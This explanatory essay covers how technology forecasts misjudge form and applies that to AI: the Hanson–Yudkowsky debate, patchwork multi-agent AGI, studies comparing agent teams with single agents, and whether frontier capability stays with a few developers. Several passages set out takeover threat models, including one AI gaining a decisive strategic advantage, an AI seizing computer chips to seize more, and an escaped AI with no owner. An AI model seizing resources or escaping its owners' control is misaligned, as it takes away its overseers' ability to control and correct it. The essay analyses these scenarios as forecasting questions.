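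In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed the Memex, a desk-like personal device on which a researcher could store documents and record links between them. Clark, Field and Richards (2010) point out in *Computer networks and the Internet* that he did not imagine connecting one person's Memex to another's. Colleagues could share their files only by sitting at the same desk. The computer-utility forecasters made the opposite mistake, assuming that machines would be networked but not foreseeing that people would have their own. Clark and colleagues suggest that in 1945 there were hints of how machines might compute and store information, but none of how they might communicate, because telephone and radio were meant for people.

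The oversight persisted in 1962, when Doug Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote a 132-page report on using computers to strengthen human thinking and did not discuss teamwork until page 105. He called it a "bonus feature that wasn't easily foreseen", though his own experiments had shown a "phenomenal boost" when people worked together through a computer.

Larry Roberts, a designer of the ARPAnet, the American research network that came before the Internet, underrated communication as a use for it. In 1967 he listed five uses: balancing work between computers, sending messages, sharing data, sharing programs and running programs on a distant machine. He wrote that messages were "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Users took to email as soon as they had it, and it became the network's dominant application. Roberts was right about what the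 network would physically look like. But anyone using his list to predict who would want a connection would have expected laboratories short of computing power and missed nearly everyone who wanted to send messages.

Forecasters also misjudged who would control the network. Engineers in the 1970s argued over two designs. In a *datagram* network the core does little more than forward packets of data, and the users' computers do the rest. A *virtual circuit* network does more in the core, which gives its operator more power. The Internet follows the datagram design. In 1994 some members of a US National Academies committee on the future of networking would not let its report name the Internet as the future network, because they expected businesses, particularly telecommunications companies, to replace it with their own design. The telecommunications industry's main alternative, a virtual circuit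 design, did not match the Internet's commercial success.

### AI forecasts that copied the AI of the day

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with many processors specialized for logical deduction. Its planners assumed that intelligent programs would work by drawing inferences from stored facts and rules, as the expert systems of the time did. Meanwhile, American companies were selling *Lisp machines*, computers designed around the main programming language of AI research. By the late 1980s cheap general-purpose workstations could run the same programs well enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The Japanese project ended without a commercial successor. Its planners correctly expected AI to need special hardware with many processors working at once. But the chips that run today's models specialize in the arithmetic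 of neural networks, and they descend from graphics chips.

Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) collects more recent examples. In a much-cited 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. After neural networks overturned that assumption, economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines", because the systems of the mid-2010s learned to predict labels from examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

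These descriptions of AI's abilities also suggest what form it would take. If a programmer has to write rules for every task, or a firm has to train a predictor on its own labelled examples, the natural result is a separate system for each job. A single model that writes, programs and answers questions fits neither description.

Erdil recommends reasoning from the difficulty of the task instead, for example by asking how much computation the human brain uses. He accepts that extrapolation works better for tasks AI can already do to some degree. But his comparison is a little unfair to the extrapolators, because the forecasts he criticizes have had time to fail, while his best-known example of the other method, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be tested yet.

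### What caused the errors

Several of these forecasters extended a trend that was about to stop or had never started. Believers in Grosch's law assumed that large computers would remain better value, and Ford assumed that shielding would get lighter. However, extending the trend would have produced very good forecasts for electricity. Larger and more efficient power stations outcompeted smaller ones from the 1900s until the mid-1960s, when gains in efficiency levelled off.

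Other errors came from a missing *complement*, a second technology that the first needs to reach its eventual form. Bush lacked a way to link machines, and the computer-utility forecasters did not expect a cheap processor. Central power stations had to wait for alternating current, which in 1896 carried electricity from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, about twenty miles away. Before that, a sensible observer might have predicted a small station every few blocks. A forecaster who does think of the second technology can still misjudge how the two will interact. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which people expected to replace horses. But passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905.

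Forecasters also overlooked what owners wanted and what was safe to have near the public. People bought their own computers partly because they wanted control, and radiation rules out home reactors. Factory owners in 1907 presumably liked controlling their own power supply too, but most gave it up once a utility offered good enough terms. A forecaster who had learned from the personal computer that users insist on control would therefore have been wrong about electricity.

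The causes are therefore easier to identify afterwards than to use in advance. Goodman did unusually well in 1945 because he worked from a physical limit, which no change in price or taste could remove, but most questions about a technology's form have no limit that firm. Goodman also said that a way of getting energy from light elements instead of uranium would overturn his conclusion.

### How often are forecasts of form wrong?

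These cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. People remember failed predictions because they are funny, and some of the funniest may never have been made. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but no record from the time supports this. IBM has traced the line to a stockholders' meeting in 1953, where Watson's son said that the company had expected a sales trip to bring five orders for a new machine but got 18. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* presents Ken Olsen's supposed doubts about home computers as a similar failed prediction, but the evidence for them comes from a hostile witness.

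Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho reviewed published computer forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964 to find out whether experts had really failed to see the machine's potential. Their 2004 study, summarized in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, found that experts underestimated computers only before 1950. Expectations became wildly optimistic in the 1950s, though sales also soared, and forecasts were realistic from 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho were examining whether people had guessed the size of the market too low or too high. Greenberger published his essay on the computer utility in 1964, at the end of the "realistic" period. He correctly predicted that computing would grow enormously but misjudged which machines most people would use for it.

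Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had named in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Using a fixed list avoids the problem of selecting only the forecasts that now look funny. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had happened in time, but about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. That is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but the panel judged whether each innovation had arrived by 2000 and did not rate its form separately.

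Marking a forecast's form separately from its other details could change the result considerably. Gernsback also predicted a "wrist-talkie", a radio worn on the wrist that would reach friends thousands of miles away through the telephone companies. He described the form of a smartwatch rather well, but he wrongly thought it would run on atomic energy, and "not very distant future" was a poor guide to the date.

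## One AI system or many

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overpowered the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility. Hanson expected many competing systems, whose owners would trade and copy one another's improvements. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is slang for the sudden jump in ability. One example used in the debate was Doug Engelbart, whose 1962 report left teamwork until page 105.

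Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can undercut almost every industry. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 it could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had helped too little in improving the tools themselves, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that did the improving.

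According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in the same book, Hanson thought there was a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10 per cent. Hanson still agreed that somebody should be working on the danger.

### Why one system might outrun the rest

The forecast that a single AI system will dominate depends on three premises. There must be a compact, general method of thinking to discover, an AI that uses it must improve very fast, and whoever has it first must be able to outpace everyone else.

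Yudkowsky believed in a compact method because he thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and that good architecture came from deep insights. In a live debate in 2011, he compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function. Hanson compared it to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of little things. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends Yudkowsky's side with the example of the human brain. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's. Yet humans used the same brain, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and guesses that somebody who found it could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card.

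Byrnes does not think that large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, have this core or will ever reach superintelligence, so he has to explain why nobody has found the better method, given how much money it would make. He concedes that such overlooked breakthroughs are rare but offers a few precedents, including wheels on suitcases.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the forecast of a single dominant system widely known, expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

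rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If a fixed team does the research and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If the AI does the research itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and progress becomes exponential. But if the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and progress is steady again. The formula doesn't determine which of these will happen. Hanson complained that anyone can derive growth that accelerates to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns.

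Byrnes expects fast progress for a different reason from most people who now expect it. *AI 2027* predicts that improving AI will be hard and get harder, but that AIs doing the research will supply a growing effort equivalent to millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the new method will need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. That could take two years or a single training run, and the AI would not need to improve itself.

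The leader's advantage depends heavily on this speed. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable. For this reason, Bostrom thought that a very fast takeoff would probably leave one project with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world, and that a slow one would more likely leave several projects in contention.

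Byrnes forecasts one dominant AI system, but he also says training would need so little hardware that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. The winner would then have to act before any of them caught up. He thinks it could, because the first AI to seize some computer chips would be better placed to seize more. His forecast also differs from the usual ones by combining one dominant system with very small machines. A government that inspected every large data centre might therefore have no warning of the system.

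### Why many systems might share the work

Hanson based his case on the history of growth. He counted three jumps in the world's growth rate, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and noted that the gains were shared more equally each time. Chimpanzees got nothing from the rise of humans. Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early but didn't take over the world, partly because it needed a large economy to trade with. Hanson attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. He expected AI developers to copy one another too, and groups that pooled their improvements to beat a newcomer who started from scratch.

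Yudkowsky answered that it would be hard for AIs to pool anything. If two AIs with different designs each learned to recognise an apple, he said, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", so it would be easier for each to learn everything afresh.

Language models have shown that both men were partly wrong. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and developers have since got remarkably far by doing something close to that. However, he also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already know, and the raw data turned out to be an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky was right that a general ability to learn would matter more than a database of hand-entered facts, which Hanson had thought might help. But he expected a well-designed mind to need little data,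 and he didn't foresee that AIs with different designs would be able to exchange ideas in plain English.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also forecast many systems, but for a different reason. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed a model called *Comprehensive AI Services*. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize it, the thesis is that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating modular services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. AI research could then accelerate without any one agent improving itself. Drexler's forecast depends on work dividing into separate jobs rather than on rival owners building separate systems, as Hanson's does, so a single company could in principle own every service.

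### How a patchwork AGI would work

Tomašev and colleagues developed the idea further in their patchwork hypothesis that general ability will first appear in a network of agents. They give the example of a financial report produced by a group of agents, none of which can do financial analysis alone. An orchestrator, Agent A, receives the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts the revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

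The agents differ partly because developers surround each model with *scaffolding* (the instructions, tools and control software that turn it into an agent). Scaffolding that makes an agent better at reading company accounts may make it worse at other work. The agents also need a common way to find one another and pass on tasks. Tomašev and colleagues point to two existing protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and think such standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. Agents may not need a central orchestrator if they can borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

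Cost is the main reason not to give every job to the strongest model. Suppose the strongest model costs $10 a task and a small one costs 10 cents, and the small one is good enough for 95 tasks in every 100. Sending all 100 to the strongest model costs $1,000. Sending it only the five hard ones, and the rest to the small model, costs $59.50. Few businesses would ignore that difference if they had a way to tell the hard tasks from the easy ones.

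The network might grow slowly at first, because firms have to reorganize before agents are much use. But it could become dense quite suddenly if common standards made adding another agent almost free. Tomašev and colleagues would also track how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, since a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival.

### Is one model already general enough?

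The hypothesis assumes that no individual model comes close to the full range of human abilities. Tomašev and colleagues supported this with research from 2024 and 2025, including a finding that most models could manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours. That evidence is out of date, because by late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single model can also search the web, read filings, run code and write the summary, which covers every job in the financial example.

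Whether an AI counts as general still depends on the standard used. Byrnes would not use the term AGI until an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. In 2025, he also expected language models to remain research aids rather than become autonomous researchers. Their results in mathematics since then make that view hard to maintain, though building such a company is a harder test.

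If a single model becomes fully general before any network does, part of the patchwork argument still holds. There would still be many systems, because businesses would use cheap specialists to save money. But general ability would have appeared first in one model, and its developer could have tested for it. The cost of the strongest model explains why a network of agents would exist, but AGI would appear there first only because individual models were too weak to be general on their own.

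### When do teams of agents beat one agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with each model working either alone or as a team of agents. The study used four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In *centralized* teams, an orchestrator directed the agents. In *decentralized* teams, the agents debated as equals. *Hybrid* teams had both an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. Teams had the same tools and total number of reasoning steps as the single agent, so they could not do better simply by doing more work.

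| Task | Best team against one agent | Worst team against one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better | 57% better |
| Finding information on the web | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Fixing software | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% worse | 70% worse |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2 per cent better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19 per cent worse.

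A centralized team raised the average finance score from 0.349 to 0.631, but single agents could also do the task, only less well, so the result is not a clear win for the patchwork example. The single agents tended to follow one line of enquiry after another and run out of steps, while the team pursued several at once. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three moves: look up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and craft it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent most of its effort discussing a job that one agent could have done alone.

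Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. If the rule is right, teams will help on fewer and fewer tasks as models improve, though they would remain useful for the hardest problems, where one agent nearly always fails.

The rule is less certain than it sounds. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical relationship behind it disappears after a correction for related results, and that Kim and colleagues checked it with only 20 tasks for each combination of model and task set. Yang and Shi then tested it in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used a team of three agents running on the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that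 used the database and an adviser on company policy. In the main analysis, the team scored on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the rule predicted that the team would do better, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on how much the team could write, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically did.

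That result may reflect this particular team more than teams in general. The orchestrator never received descriptions of the database agent's tools. When it ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter of those orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclosed the fault and built a fix, but did not repeat the full experiment with it.

There is also a mathematical argument for the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

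I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes, so an agent that makes perfect use of the original can do at least as well as a colleague who reads only the summary.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and a team the same reasoning budget, measured in *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, teams that debated averaged 0.370 and the single agent 0.290. With 500 tokens, the single agent narrowly led, 0.390 to 0.380, and at every budget above the lowest it was the best or statistically tied with the best. The theorem has two gaps that matter for forecasting. Models use long documents imperfectly, so a team that filters the material can do better.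 The theorem also assumes that everything the team knows comes from C, but agents that search different libraries bring back information the single agent never had.

None of these experiments tested a team of different specialists from different suppliers. Each team consisted of copies of one model, except in a small pilot in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), where a single model matched a team that mixed several models. The experiments also involved small teams and short tasks. Demonstrations with large teams are more impressive but lack controls. In January 2026 the coding company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser over a week without human intervention, and its chief executive said that the result "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

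### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most striking result from a large team of AI agents is a mathematical proof. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

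All the agents ran on one internal model. OpenAI's staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution as a starting point, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had received this help. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, spent another 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check.

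The run looks only partly like a patchwork AGI. It had communicating agents, a division of labour and a second model that did the checking. But the agents that found the proof were copies rather than specialists, and people did much of the orchestrating. OpenAI did not report how one agent would have done with the same amount of computation, so the run does not show that 10,000 agents think better than one. It does show that a team can save time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a single agent about 41 years at 100 tokens a second. Some of that text was surely redundant, but a single agent would have to do without almost all of it to finish in a week.

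The episode also bears on whether one AI project will pull far ahead of the rest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced solutions to closely related problems 12 hours earlier, using a variety of AI models. They and OpenAI both relied heavily on published work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of the other group's success. It says it saw none of their work but cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. This is much closer to Hanson's world, where ideas leak and projects build on shared work, than to a lone AI in a basement. But it is only one case, and it happened before any system had the powers that Yudkowsky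 and Byrnes have in mind.

### Are ten thousand copies one system?

Kim and colleagues define a single agent as one in which all reasoning happens in one place, in a single loop. By that definition, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents. An engineer counting sets of weights would find one model, or two after an upgrade. Both counts are correct, and the differences between the forecasts shrink once one considers what the copies share.

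Copies with the same weights have the same abilities and probably the same blind spots. But they can specialize if they have different tools and instructions. They can also work for opposing sides, since two companies in a lawsuit could both use the same model. Shared weights are therefore not enough to show that the copies form one power.

The forecast of a dominant system depends most on the systems' goals. Byrnes imagines a million copies of a superhuman researcher and treats them as one power, which makes sense only if they act together. If the copies had different goals, some of them might restrain the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one model would be less likely to conflict with each other, though they still could. OpenAI's agents shared a project but had opposite assignments, to prove a statement and to disprove it.

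An agent that remembers everything the other agents have seen is hard to tell apart from them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that one model playing each role in turn, within a shared conversation, matches or slightly beats a team of copies at much lower cost. For small jobs, then, the difference between one agent and many can be little more than how the software is written. With 10,000 agents the difference is real, because no model can read everything the others write.

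Hanson's forecast of many AI systems requires them to have separate owners, because he was predicting how evenly the gains would be shared. Ten thousand copies that all work for one company would not count as many in his sense, even if they disagreed with one another.

| What the copies share | Does one dominant system need it? | Would it rule out a forecast of many systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, different models could act together | No |
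| Goals | Yes, at least enough to act as one | Yes for Hanson's rivals, no for a patchwork |
| Memory | Only enough to coordinate | No, though complete sharing makes the count arbitrary |
| Owner | No, an escaped AI might have none | Yes for Hanson, no for Drexler or a patchwork |

A patchwork AGI is compatible with almost any combination, because Tomašev and colleagues define it by what a group of AI systems can do together. They compare some groups to a corporation, which acts as a unit, and others to a market, where nobody is in charge. They worry most about a network that becomes an AGI without anyone intending it, since a developer who builds one deliberately can add safeguards.

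The Navier–Stokes run was a corporation in this sense. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched its agents to it. If the agents had belonged to a thousand different firms, OpenAI would have had to ask each firm to switch.

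## Will advanced capability stay with a few developers or spread?

The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Some forecasters expect this to become normal, with a few organizations keeping the strongest AI and everyone else using weaker systems. Others expect every lead to be short, because better methods and cheaper hardware keep letting more developers do what the leader did months earlier. Both views have good evidence, partly because the changes that help small developers catch up also help large ones get further ahead.

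### What favours a few developers

Frontier AI has become extremely expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of that money presumably pays for answering customers' requests. But training is a *fixed cost*, which a developer pays once regardless of how many people use the model. A few dollars from each customer can cover that cost for a company with a hundred million customers, but not for one with a thousand.

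Revenue from one model also helps to pay for the next, which is why Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open-weight models as a matter of economics more than of ability. Epoch AI calculated that after each company reached $1 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, though Anthropic's growth may have slowed since. However, the leaders' revenue did not cover their costs. Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for 2025, which Epoch AI took from press reports, was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors made up the difference, and they can also fund new companies.

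A developer can use its best model to do research on the next one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out that if AI became good enough at improving chips and algorithms, the leading developers could deploy more and better automated workers than anyone else. Developers have at least begun to pay for such help, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". The advantage is smaller if the company also sells the model, because its rivals' engineers can then use it too.

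That gives a leading developer a reason to share less. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A developer can also withhold the model itself, or sell answers from it without publishing its weights.

### What helps others catch up

Secret methods don't stay secret indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues write that they spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and rivals who discover them independently. Methods also improve after they become public. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

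Using a model of a given ability is getting cheaper even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

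This rate gives a rough way to forecast when a use of AI will become affordable. If a task costs 100 times too much today, the wait is

ln 100 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years.

The decline slows over time, though. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines steadily between those figures, a new ability becomes 100 times cheaper in about 1.4 years. An ability that is already two years old takes about three more years to become 100 times cheaper, or longer if the slowdown continues. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article says prices may be low partly because investors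 are subsidizing customers.

These are costs of *using* a model. A business that waits 1.8 years can afford to have the task done, but it still can't train a model that does it, and it may depend on the same few companies as before. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that falling prices even help those companies. He notes that their models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance as well as smarter, so open-weight models threaten them less than one might think.

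An open-weight release transfers more than a price cut does, because the developer can't take the weights back. Followers without the weights can use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might send a strong model a million programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train a cheaper model to give similar ones. Because this requires only the answers, a developer can distil any model it can buy access to, unless the owner stops it. But a model that imitates another usually remains somewhat worse, so distillation is better for narrowing a gap than for taking the lead. It also doesn't work on a model that its owner keeps entirely private.

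### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how cheaper training affects large and small developers at the same time. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, a function they call f_h. The quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations produce, f_a. Therefore

performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

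As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*), and a given sum of money buys more performance (the *performance effect*). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train one, but a laboratory that still had $1,000 could train a better one.

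Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that each year hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so training becomes about 3.9 times more efficient. At that rate, a university with a thousandth of a company's budget can match the company's present model in about five years. By then the company, on the same budget, still has a thousand times the university's effective compute. It will also have discovered any new abilities first, including dangerous ones. When training a model is 100 times too expensive, the wait is 3.4 years, nearly twice as long as when using a model for a task is 100 times too expensive.

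In practice, the large companies spend more every year, which widens the gap between them and other developers. The gap narrows when further improvements in performance stop being useful. By the early 2000s, for example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a bigger budget could improve on that very little. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may keep their customers even then, through habit or because their AI is built into other products. In contests such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can still win most of the money.

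Some evidence suggests that the access effect has been strong. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and estimates each model's training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about 11 times Kimi K2.5's training compute, and Grok 4 had scored 147 with about 86 times Kimi K2.5's. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the three scores are too close to rank. Still, Moonshot seems to have needed far less compute than the leaders had used months before, and the 3.9-fold yearly improvement would not explain the whole difference. Distillation, unusually good engineering at Moonshot, or wasteful training runs by the leaders could account for part of it.

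### Why the gap can close on one measure and grow on another

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually have models nearly as good as the best. Their argument relies on diminishing returns. They measure a model by its *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next fragment of a text, and use a standard formula for how loss falls with training compute C:

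loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With their value of 0.155 for α, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above L₀. The next tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of what is left above L₀, so the improvement is smaller.

Now suppose two developers each start with $1,000 and C₀ operations. One spends $1,000 on every later model and gains only from better hardware and algorithms, so its effective compute grows by a factor of a = 3.9 a year. The other also increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows by b = 14. After t years the difference in their losses is

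gap = A(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(bᵗC₀)^(−α).

Both terms shrink towards zero. The frontier developer's term shrinks faster at first, which opens a gap. Once that term is close to zero, the frontier developer has little left to gain and the other developer catches up. With these numbers, the gap is widest after about 3.3 years.

It is less clear that people care about loss. In a second paper, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a group that includes all three of the original researchers, show that the conclusion can reverse when the measure changes. They consider a task of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε. To finish the whole task with probability q, an AI can attempt about

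n ≈ −ln q ÷ ε steps.

An AI that fails on 1 per cent of steps can finish a 69-step task half the time, while one that fails on 0.1 per cent can finish a 693-step task just as often. On a test of single steps they would score 99 and 99.9 per cent, so a buyer might well consider them equally good, even though the second can do tasks ten times as long.

The table shows both measures for the two developers, assuming that the error rate per step falls in proportion to the loss above the floor and that both developers start with an AI that can do one-hour tasks.

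| Years | Frontier developer's compute, as a multiple of the other's | Gap in loss | Longest task, fixed budget | Longest task, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 1.9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 8.3 hours | 60 hours |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 69 hours | 3,600 hours |

The columns describe the same models. By year 20, the loss gap has nearly disappeared, but the frontier AI can do tasks about 50 times as long.

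Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a measure P of performance "meek" if, for any growth rates b > a > 1,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

Every measure with an upper bound is meek, provided that more compute never makes it worse. Both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them must vanish. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow indeed. If performance grows with log C, the gap is t(log b − log a), which widens by the same amount every year. A second logarithm turns the gap into one that settles at log(log b ÷ log a), or about 0.66 for the two developers here. (The proof for unbounded measures also needs the growth to be reasonably smooth.)

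Beating the world chess champion once took a supercomputer and now takes only a cheap phone. A better engine can still beat the phone, though, and more compute may keep producing better engines for many more orders of magnitude. A forecaster has to decide whether a given task is more like beating a human or beating another engine. Checking a form for mistakes is probably like beating a human, because a correct form can't be improved further. Running a company against competitors that also use AI is more like playing another engine.

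Many dangerous abilities may require a model only to reach a threshold. If a novice needs a certain amount of help to make a weapon, a model that can give that much help is dangerous even if frontier models could give better help. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach such thresholds eventually, though the number of targets an attacker can hit at once may have no upper bound.

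These theorems concern the very long run, and the assumption of ever-growing investment fails well before that. By year 20 in the table, the frontier developer would have to spend about $110 trillion on a single training run, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Fogelson and colleagues accept that exponential spending can continue only if revenue keeps up. If revenue falls behind, the gap in compute may shrink. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that all developers share improvements in hardware and algorithms. A leader that kept its AI's discoveries secret would widen the gap and delay the convergence, though on a bounded measure the others would still catch up unless shared progress stopped altogether.

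Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their first paper, whose formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Models now also learn by trial and error and from data that other models generate, and it is uncertain whether the same diminishing returns apply. Interconnects suggests that developers of closed models might pull ahead in one area by training directly on user feedback, which developers that publish their weights for others to run may never see.

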